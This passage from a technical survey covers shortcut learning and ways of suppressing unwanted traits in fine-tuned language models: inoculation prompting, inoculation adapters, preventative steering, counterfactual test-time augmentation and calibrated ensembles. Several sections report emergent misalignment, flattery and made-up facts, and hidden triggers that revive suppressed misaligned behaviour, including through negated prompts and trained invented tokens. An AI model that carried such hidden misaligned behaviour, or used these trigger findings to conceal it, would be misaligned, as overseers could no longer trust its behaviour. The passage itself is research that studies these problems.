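The gates change how the model behaves. Chung and colleagues measured how sharply the probability of the target answer responds to small changes in each gate. With instructions to focus on the task signal, sensitivity was 0.184 for the task-signal gates and 0.071 for the shortcut gates. With instructions to ignore the task signal, it was 0.069 for the task-signal gates and 0.153 for the shortcut gates. Assigning the adapters to random groups removed nearly all the difference.

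The paper's "decision stability" is the share of predictions that stay the same when the researchers remove the shortcut features. It does not measure accuracy, since a model that answered "comedy" for every film would be perfectly stable. FiLoRA's predictions changed less than those of full fine-tuning, ordinary LoRA and prompting, but this does not show that they were more accurate. In a separate set of curves, accuracy falls more slowly for FiLoRA as the researchers suppress more of the shortcut. This is evidence of robustness, but none of the paper's tables compares FiLoRA's accuracy on ordinary data with that of ordinary fine-tuning. Scores for image captions stayed close together under different instructions, but these were not compared with an ordinary fine-tuned model's scores either.

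### Inoculation prompting

Training data often teach a wanted behavior and an unwanted one together. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) separate the two by adding to each training example an instruction that elicits the unwanted behavior, then leaving the instruction out at test time.

In the simplest example, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model used Spanish and capitals even for unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered unrelated questions in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

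The likely mechanism resembles product of experts, where the main model gets only a weak gradient from examples that the bias-only model already solves. Here the instruction makes Spanish answers probable from the start, so training does little to shift the weights toward Spanish in general. Capitals are still improbable, so the model learns to use them.

To test this account, Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model two new associations, writing in capitals after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish with one of these sentences in front. "You are Bob" reduced the learning of Spanish about as much as a direct instruction to speak Spanish did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, so the account doesn't explain everything.

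Inoculation can also reduce the broad effects of narrow training. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the effect, and the models still learned the narrow task.

Even the Spanish example had a side effect in GPT-4.1, where inoculating against Spanish also made the model worse at learning to write in capital letters. Tan and colleagues could not explain this, and it did not happen in Qwen.

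### Why a wanted trait can disappear too

A second paper offers a rough model of when this happens. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), also in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, score a trait *T* in the model's answers and predict

*T*_new = *T*_old + *k* · (*T*_data − *T*_prompted)

*T*_old is the original model's level without the instruction, *T*_prompted is its level with the instruction, and *T*_data is the level in the training answers. The constant *k* measures how much of the change carries over to ordinary prompts, and it was usually close to 1 in the experiments.

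Suppose the training answers score 80 for brevity, and the original model scores 30, or 78 when told to be brief. With *k* = 1, the inoculated model ends at 32, having barely learned to be brief. Now suppose the wanted trait is empathy and the unwanted trait is playfulness. The training answers score 80 for empathy, and the original model scores 40. If telling the original model to be playful also raises its empathy to 70, the inoculated model ends at only 50 for empathy, because the instruction has supplied part of the trait that training was meant to teach.

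Wichers and colleagues found that when the fine-tuning data for GPT-4.1 mini were playful and brief, inoculating against brevity removed almost all of the brevity and kept almost all of the playfulness. But when the data were empathetic and playful, inoculating against playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy.

The equation also suggests a quick check before training, measuring how strongly each candidate instruction brings out the unwanted trait. In four settings, this measure predicted an instruction's success, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But it can miss an ineffective instruction. In a task meant to reduce agreement with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Preliminary experiments suggest that inoculation weakens as training goes on, perhaps because the model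 stops following the instruction.

### Inoculation adapters across nine setups

An instruction can't bring out a trait that the model refuses to show or has not yet learned. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with a LoRA adapter:

1. Train the adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze it, attach it to the model and train a second adapter on the real task data.
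3. Discard the first adapter and keep the second.

Two other versions add gates. In one, the gates can weaken the frozen adapter for each token. In the other, complementary gates also weaken the task adapter wherever the frozen one is strong.

The comparison covers nine setups, each with a wanted and an unwanted trait, in models from five families. One pairs writing in French with emergent misalignment from reckless advice about extreme sports. The rivals include inoculation prompting and preventative steering, which adds a fixed vector for the unwanted trait to the model's activity during training:

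*h* ← *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the activity at one layer, *v* is the vector and α is its strength. The vector is removed at test time. Riché and colleagues also tried projecting the unwanted directions out of the activity during training, and adding a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the original on neutral text. The table gives their average results for the adapters.

| Inoculation adapter | Suppression of the unwanted trait | Retention of the wanted trait |
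|---|---|---|
| Plain | Strongest of the three | Below prompting and preventative steering |
| Gated | Stronger than preventative steering | About the same as preventative steering |
| Complementary gates | About the same as preventative steering | About the same as ordinary fine-tuning |

On average, stronger suppression also reduced the wanted trait more, but not in every setup. In the French setup, the plain and gated adapters suppressed misalignment more than prompting did and kept a similar amount of French. Projection and the KL penalty did worse on average than the best adapters.

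The confidence intervals for the averages are wide, so the adapters' advantage could be small. But the comparison did not favour the adapters, since in four setups prompting and steering were scored on the best of three candidate instructions, while the adapters had one attempt.

Adapters did best where prompting can't work. In one setup, the training answers were in French, encrypted with a cipher that the original model could not produce. With all three adapters, the model learned some French but did not reliably learn the cipher, even though the training data contained no unencrypted French. Inoculation prompting did not prevent the model from learning the cipher.

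A control experiment suggests that part of the suppression is not selective. Riché and colleagues replaced the frozen adapter with one trained on an unrelated trait, and the model still learned somewhat less of both the wanted and the unwanted trait. One explanation is that the model learned to show both traits only when that adapter was attached. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect.

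### How a wanted trait differs from in-domain accuracy

A crude method of suppressing an unwanted trait can also remove a wanted one, just as it can reduce in-domain accuracy. For example, setting the learning rate to zero would stop the model from learning any unwanted traits, but it would also stop the model from learning anything else.

The two cases differ in what the unwanted feature contributes. A shortcut produces correct answers on in-domain data, so ignoring it can lower accuracy however good the method is. Writing in capitals doesn't depend on Spanish, so a model can fully learn to write in capitals without learning to write in Spanish. Any loss of capitals when Spanish is suppressed therefore comes from the method or the model.

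The tests also differ. Riché and colleagues measure traits on prompts from outside the training source, so their retention scores show how far a wanted trait has generalised. A successfully inoculated model would be expected to do badly on held-out examples of capitalised Spanish, because it would write English.

One of Wichers and colleagues' tasks is closer to the shortcut problem. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a score of 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this link. Adding "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" to the training prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut on the reversed data. Similar sentences about food or shoe size did much worse.

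The main comparison leaves out accuracy on data where ambiance still predicts the score. In the training data, ambiance alone determines whether a score is high or low, so a model that ignores it must do worse there on any review whose wording is unclear. The experiment is good evidence that inoculation can make a model more robust to a known shortcut, but it doesn't show how much in-domain accuracy is lost.

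### Suppressed traits that return

Inoculation often hides a trait instead of removing it. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculation cut misaligned answers from 11 to 2 percent when the model had no system prompt (an instruction placed before a conversation). With some system prompts, the rate rose to 13 percent. In a related experiment, the prompts that raised the rate included "Adopt a HHH LLM character", where HHH stands for helpful, honest and harmless.

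Riché and colleagues saw the same weakness in three of their setups. After inoculation prompting, the unwanted trait returned under prompts that shared words or sentence structure with the training instruction, and even under prompts that negated it, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant". The plain adapter produced no such triggers, probably because what had elicited the trait in training was no longer there. The gated adapter produced a few weak ones. The version with complementary gates, which kept most of the wanted trait, had the most hidden triggers, with clear ones in two setups. An automated search for further triggers in the plain and gated versions found none, though it can't prove that none exist.

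Replacing the English instruction with an invented word helps in some cases. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a new token to stand for the unwanted trait, so that users can't type it. With a method that used an English label, 12 to 32 percent of answers were misaligned when a user typed the label, compared with at most 8 percent with the new token. But with the token, OLMo models showed the wanted trait in only 15 to 49 percent of answers, compared with about 50 percent with the English label, and control experiments traced the loss to the trained token. Outside emergent misalignment, the method worked on one task, partly worked on another and failed on two. A rival method that deletes the unwanted trait left less of it in the answers, but kept less of the wanted trait on Qwen and Gemma models.

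*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that an invented word can become a trigger. Every prompt containing the word increased misalignment. Prompts that negated it or replaced it with English synonyms often did too, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

### Side effects that general benchmarks miss

A stable score on a general benchmark doesn't show that steering changed only its target. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged either flattery or made-up facts, and used preventative steering to oppose each trait. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs, and the answers stayed coherent. The models' compliance with harmful requests from a standard test changed far more. The table shows the results for made-up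 facts, a trait that the models expressed at 89 percent or more without steering.

| Model | Trait left at full steering (%) | Harmful compliance, no steering (%) | Harmful compliance, full steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

In the Llama model, steering barely reduced the trait it was meant to suppress but cut harmful compliance by almost two-thirds. Tang and colleagues think this may partly undo damage from the fine-tuning data, which seem to have made the models more compliant. With flattery, the side effects were smaller and mixed. In Llama, harmful compliance rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent on one test and fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 percent on another. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences this small could be noise, but the drops of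 39 points or more in the table are unlikely to be.

Side effects can also depend on how many tokens a method steers. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) presents a method that steers models by changing selected SAE features. When the researchers steered every token of MMLU questions instead of only the last one, the older methods broke down at their best settings, and the models wrote fragments of web addresses. The new method lost little accuracy.

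Training a model on even a harmless trait also changes other traits. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to strengthen or weaken 24 traits, one at a time, in three models, and measured the effect on the rest. The average change in an untargeted trait was about a quarter as large as the change in the targeted one. Some of these changes were unwanted. For example, fine-tuning the models to be more cooperative also made all three more willing to comply with harmful requests.

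These effects are hard to predict by reasoning alone. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the side effects of fine-tuning that Hunter and colleagues measured. Results from the same fine-tuning on other models had a correlation of 0.71. Testing the fine-tuning on a smaller or cheaper model, and scoring that model on many traits, is therefore a better precaution than listing side effects that seem likely.

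## Can a shortcut be corrected at prediction time?

A user who knows the shortcut and can edit it in the input can remove much of its influence on a trained model's predictions without retraining. Like most methods applied during training, this loses whatever accuracy the shortcut added in-domain. To use the shortcut where it works and drop or reverse it where it fails, the user needs more information, usually a batch of unlabelled examples from the new source.

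### Averaging over edited inputs

Matton and colleagues call their method counterfactual test-time augmentation (CTTA). It has three steps:

1. Edit the input into one version for each value of the shortcut, leaving everything else unchanged.
2. Run the trained model on each version.
3. Take a weighted average of the output probabilities.

With *m* for the trained model's probability of label 1 and weights *w*ₛ that sum to one, the prediction is

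*f*(*x*) = Σₛ *w*ₛ(*x*) · *m*(*x* edited to *s*)

A biography of a woman and the same biography rewritten about a man produce the same pair of edits, so the average can't depend on the original gender as long as the weights don't either.

The best weights are *P*(*S* = *s* | *T* = *t*), which is how often each shortcut value occurs among training examples with the same task signal. With these weights, the average equals *q*, the best shortcut-invariant predictor. The earlier dataset has equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and 90 percent of the nurses and 10 percent of the surgeons are women. Suppose the duties in one biography make "nurse" 90 percent probable on their own. A model that has learned this data perfectly gives "nurse" a probability of 0.99 for the female version and 0.50 for the male one. Of the training biographies with such duties, 82 percent are about women, so the weighted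 average is 0.82 · 0.99 + 0.18 · 0.50 ≈ 0.90, which matches the probability based on the duties alone.

Equal weights would give 0.74, which is too low, but they still rank biographies correctly. Setting the shortcut to a given value shifts every example's log-odds by the same amount, so stronger evidence of nursing raises the model's output for both versions, and so raises any fixed-weight average of them. Fixed weights do lose calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right.

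The correct weights depend on the training data, which a user may not have. A language model can sometimes supply them, because it also assigns a probability to the text itself. After training on these biographies, it should find "she changed the dressings" more probable than "he changed the dressings". Weighting each version by its probability gives the right weights under two conditions:

- The model's text probabilities match the training distribution. This is plausible if fine-tuning covered the input text as well as the answers, and much less so if it covered only the answers.
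- The versions differ in probability only because of the shortcut, and not because one edit is longer or clumsier.

Matton and colleagues' full method, Select-CTTA, runs three checks on unlabelled test data and uses equal weights if any fails. First, editing the shortcut must shift the model's log-odds by at least 0.5 on average, since otherwise the choice of weights hardly matters. Second, the median weight on any one version must not exceed 0.8. Third, the weight on the shortcut value that favours label 1 must rise with the content's evidence for label 1, with a rank correlation of at least 0.5.

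### Maths grading and biographies

The experiments used six open models from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the model judged whether a worked maths solution was correct, and the input ended with the user saying that it was correct, that it was incorrect, or that they were unsure. In the other, the model classified biographies as those of attorneys or paralegals, with gender as the shortcut. In training, the user said the solution was incorrect for 95 percent of the incorrect solutions and 5 percent of the correct ones, and 95 percent of the attorneys and 5 percent of the paralegals were men. The main test reversed both correlations.

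Matton and colleagues score the models by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of positive examples a classifier accepts against the share of negative ones it accepts, as the acceptance threshold changes. The area under it is the ranking measure from earlier sections, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means the ranking is almost completely reversed.

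The table shows averages over the six models after fine-tuning on all input and answer tokens. "Balanced training" means fine-tuning on data where the shortcut and the label are unrelated.

| Task | Link at test time | Ordinary model | Select-CTTA | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Reversed | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Maths | None | 0.563 | 0.725 | 0.703 |
| Maths | Same as in training | 0.961 | 0.725 | 0.707 |
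| Occupation | Reversed | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation | None | 0.747 | 0.924 | 0.949 |
| Occupation | Same as in training | 0.988 | 0.921 | 0.958 |

On reversed data, correcting the predictions worked about as well as retraining. The small advantage on maths may come from the weights, which contain some evidence about the label. A model trained on this data gives an approving opinion a higher probability when it follows a correct solution.

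Select-CTTA reduces in-domain performance when the shortcut has the same link to the label as in training. On maths, it lowers AUROC by 0.236. Balanced training lowers AUROC slightly more, so the loss comes from ignoring the opinion rather than from how Select-CTTA ignores it. On occupations, Select-CTTA loses 0.067 and balanced training only 0.030, which suggests that about half of the loss is avoidable. When the shortcut carries no information, Select-CTTA still clearly beats the ordinary model on both tasks.

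The same pattern holds when the training link is weaker. With a strength of 75 percent instead of 95, the ordinary model scored 0.878 on reversed biographies and Select-CTTA scored 0.957. When training contained no link, they scored 0.949 and 0.950, so the correction did no harm.

Correction at prediction time can't restore task knowledge that the model never acquired, however. When fine-tuning covered only the answers, equal-weight CTTA on maths scored 0.783 after training without a link, 0.796 after a 75 percent link and 0.676 after a 95 percent link. A very strong shortcut probably let the models fit most of the training data without learning much about how to check a solution.

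The results also look better in AUROC than in accuracy. On reversed maths data, Select-CTTA raised accuracy from 5.9 to 59.7 percent after all-token fine-tuning. After answer-only fine-tuning it reached 52.1 percent, while balanced training reached 71.5. Giving the three edited versions equal weight is a likely cause of the low accuracy. In training, "correct" and "unsure" opinions both appeared mostly with correct solutions, so two of the three versions push the model toward "correct". If a solution's content favours neither answer, the three versions would give "correct" probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, which average 0.65. The average falls below 0.5 only if the content alone makes "correct" less than about 13 percent probable. Moving the threshold could fix this, but choosing a new one would require some labelled examples. Matton and colleagues report accuracy only for reversed data,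 so the in-domain loss in accuracy is unknown.

The method needs a shortcut that someone can change without changing the right answer. Swapping an opinion sentence is trivial. The biographies needed Claude Opus to rewrite names and pronouns and a second model to check the result. Editing out a "not" would often change the label, so CTTA suits features that are irrelevant in Joshi and colleagues' sense and not necessary ones. (*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) also corrects predictions without retraining, in clinical text.)

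### Combining an ordinary model with a robust one

CTTA ignores the shortcut even where it is reliable. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) instead average the output probabilities of an ordinary model and a robust one. Before averaging, they divide each model's raw scores by a constant, chosen so that the model's average confidence equals its accuracy on in-domain validation data. Without this step, an overconfident ordinary model could determine the combined prediction on nearly every example.

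Their theory adds the two models' log-odds, which is the best way to combine them in-domain if both are calibrated and their outputs are independent given the label. The earlier example, with a task signal that is right 80 percent of the time and a shortcut that is right 90 percent, shows what happens after a shift. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Predictor | Shortcut as in training | Shortcut absent | Shortcut reversed |
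|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut only | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Task signal only | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Both, log-odds added | 90 | 80 | 10 |

If the shortcut disappears, the shortcut-only model has no evidence for any label, so the ensemble's prediction depends on the task signal. If the shortcut reverses, the shortcut-only model is confidently wrong and the ensemble makes the same errors. Kumar and colleagues prove that the ensemble is at least as accurate as either of its two models when shortcut features are missing, or when both models' evidence weakens to the same degree. When the shortcut reverses, the ensemble's accuracy is between those of the two models. These results also assume that the labels are equally common, or at least that their frequencies don't change.

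Eleven natural shifts, all in photographs, drawings or satellite data, fit the favourable case. On average, the ordinary models scored 88.7 percent in-domain and 65.2 percent OOD, the robust ones 86.8 and 72.3, and the calibrated ensembles 90.3 and 74.5. The ensembles therefore avoided the trade-off on average, although each needs two models at prediction time. (Weight averaging avoids this, but only if both models have the same architecture.)

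The shortcuts were reversed in the two text datasets. In MNLI the shortcut was negation. In a set of online comments it was the mention of a Christian identity, which was associated with harmless comments in training. The robust models were trained with group DRO, which minimizes loss on the worst-performing group. The table includes a simpler ensemble that adds the two models' uncalibrated scores.

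| Model | MNLI, in-domain (%) | MNLI, worst group (%) | Comments, in-domain (%) | Comments, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9 | 65.5 | 92.8 | 56.8 |
| Robust | 81.5 | 77.4 | 86.3 | 84.2 |
| Uncalibrated ensemble | 82.9 | 73.1 | 90.4 | 76.0 |

On MNLI, the ensemble gained 7.6 points on the worst group and lost nothing in-domain, so it avoided the trade-off by the standard used here. The robust model still did better on the worst group. These are single runs. On the comments, the ensemble kept most of the robustness but lost 2.4 points in-domain. So a reversed shortcut limits what an ensemble can gain, but the ensemble can still be useful.

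Tuning the mixture weights on in-domain data worked less well than calibration. Over all fourteen datasets, OOD accuracy averaged 74.7 percent with calibration, 73.1 percent without it, and 72.1 percent when the researchers chose the weights for in-domain accuracy. Tuning this way favours the ordinary model, because the shortcut raises in-domain accuracy. On the comments, worst-group accuracy with the tuned weights was 60.3 percent.

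### Relearning the shortcut from unlabelled data

An ensemble can't detect that a shortcut has reversed. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* handles this case with the provisional labels described earlier, which a stable predictor gives to unlabelled examples from the new source. A formula corrects for the errors in them. Write *Ŷ* for the provisional label, and ε₀ and ε₁ for the shares of true 0s and true 1s that it labels correctly. Then

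*P*(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*) = [ *P*(*Ŷ* = 1 | *S* = *s*) + ε₀ − 1 ] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

In the earlier two-feature task, both ε's are 0.625, so the formula corrects a 40 percent share of provisional 1s to the true share of 10 percent. The method then adds the log-odds from the shortcut to those from the stable predictor and subtracts the log-odds of the label's overall frequency. A shortcut that no longer predicts the label then has no effect on the result, while one whose relationship to the label has reversed shifts the prediction in the opposite direction.

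The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- **Stability.** The stable feature's relation to the label is the same in the new data, and the predictor's probabilities are calibrated. Calibration is also what makes it possible to estimate the two ε's without any true labels.
- **Independence.** The stable feature and the shortcut are independent given the label.
- **Information.** The stable feature predicts the label better than chance in the new data. A weak one is enough in principle, but as ε₀ + ε₁ approaches 1, the formula divides by almost nothing and the method needs far more data.

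An example shows why independence matters. Suppose the stable feature and the shortcut are two fair coins. In the first case, the label is 1 only when both coins show heads. In the second, it is 1 only when the stable coin shows heads and the shortcut coin shows tails. Heads on the shortcut coin therefore makes label 1 more likely in the first case and impossible in the second. Yet the unlabelled data and the relation between the stable coin and the label are the same in both cases, so no method could use that information to distinguish them.

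Mild violations of the independence assumption may not matter much. On an artificial dataset that broke it, adaptation still raised accuracy from 74.9 to 88.6 percent. On a version of Colored MNIST, adaptation raised accuracy from 70.6 to 88.1 percent, compared with 89.9 for a model trained on labelled examples from the new source. The gains were smaller on more realistic images. On sketches of objects, for example, accuracy rose from 69.7 to 71.8 percent, while ordinary training scored 65.4. None of the tests used text. The method learns to separate stable features from shortcuts by comparing several training sources in which the shortcut's reliability differs, and a corpus like MNLI doesn't come with such sources for word overlap.

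*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) uses a related form of adaptation, and its experiments include text. It assumes that only the frequency of each combination of label and shortcut changes between training and test. The method estimates the new frequencies from unlabelled test data by alternating between guessing each example's combination and updating the totals, then adjusts the predictions to match. It improved on both ordinary training and methods that aim for invariance, but it needs shortcut annotations in the training data.

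### Suppressing one word during reasoning

Language models that write out their reasoning can also depend on words that should have no effect. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, look for one such word in each prompt and suppress it:

1. Let the model write its full response.
2. Delete each prompt word in turn, and measure how much the average log-probability of that response changes.
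3. Starting with the most influential word, ask the same model whether the response depends on it, and stop at the first word that it judges unnecessary.
4. Set that word's stored keys and values to zero, so that it adds nothing directly to later computation, and generate the response again.

Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 3.9 points for a four-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model and by 1.1 to 1.5 points for three larger models. The comparison of rules for choosing the word is more useful here. The table gives each rule's accuracy on GSM8K (school maths problems) and AQUA-RAT (algebra problems).

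| Word suppressed | Qwen 3.5 (4 billion), GSM8K (%) | Same model, AQUA-RAT (%) | Gemma 3 (12 billion), GSM8K (%) | Same model, AQUA-RAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 69.7 | 86.5 | 65.4 |
| Most influential | 44.2 | 60.6 | 67.9 | 60.2 |
| Most influential judged necessary | 71.7 | 64.3 | 82.0 | 65.0 |
| Most influential judged unnecessary | 81.2 | 73.2 | 87.8 | 67.3 |

Suppressing a word that the response needs lowered accuracy in every case, by 0.4 to 5.4 points. Using influence alone to choose the word was far worse, probably because the most influential word is often a number in the problem. DBR shares this weakness of selecting words by influence.

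The size of that gap is hard to interpret. The most influential word must be either necessary or unnecessary, so suppressing it shouldn't cause more errors than the last two rows combined. On GSM8K it does for both models, probably because the comparisons treat numbers differently. Jiang and colleagues mention a separate rule that protects numbers from suppression. If so, some of the benefit comes from that rule rather than the model's judgement. The question put to the model also includes strong hints, such as that numbers are almost always necessary and words like "the" almost never are.

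Even with these safeguards, the selection makes mistakes. On the GSM8K questions where a word was suppressed, 13.5 percent of the smaller Qwen model's answers changed from wrong to right and 4.6 percent from right to wrong. The suppressed words included many negations, which can determine the answer. They also included words from the instructions, such as "sentences", "final" and "concise", so part of the gain might come from loosening a limit on response length. The model's 8.9-point gain on GSM8K shrank to 5.5 points with random sampling on a subset of questions.

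The experiment shows that removing one unneeded influence can raise accuracy on ordinary test sets, though this takes about two to three times as much computing time per question. None of the five benchmarks had a reversed cue, and the models had no task-specific fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't test whether the same procedure would find a shortcut learned during fine-tuning.
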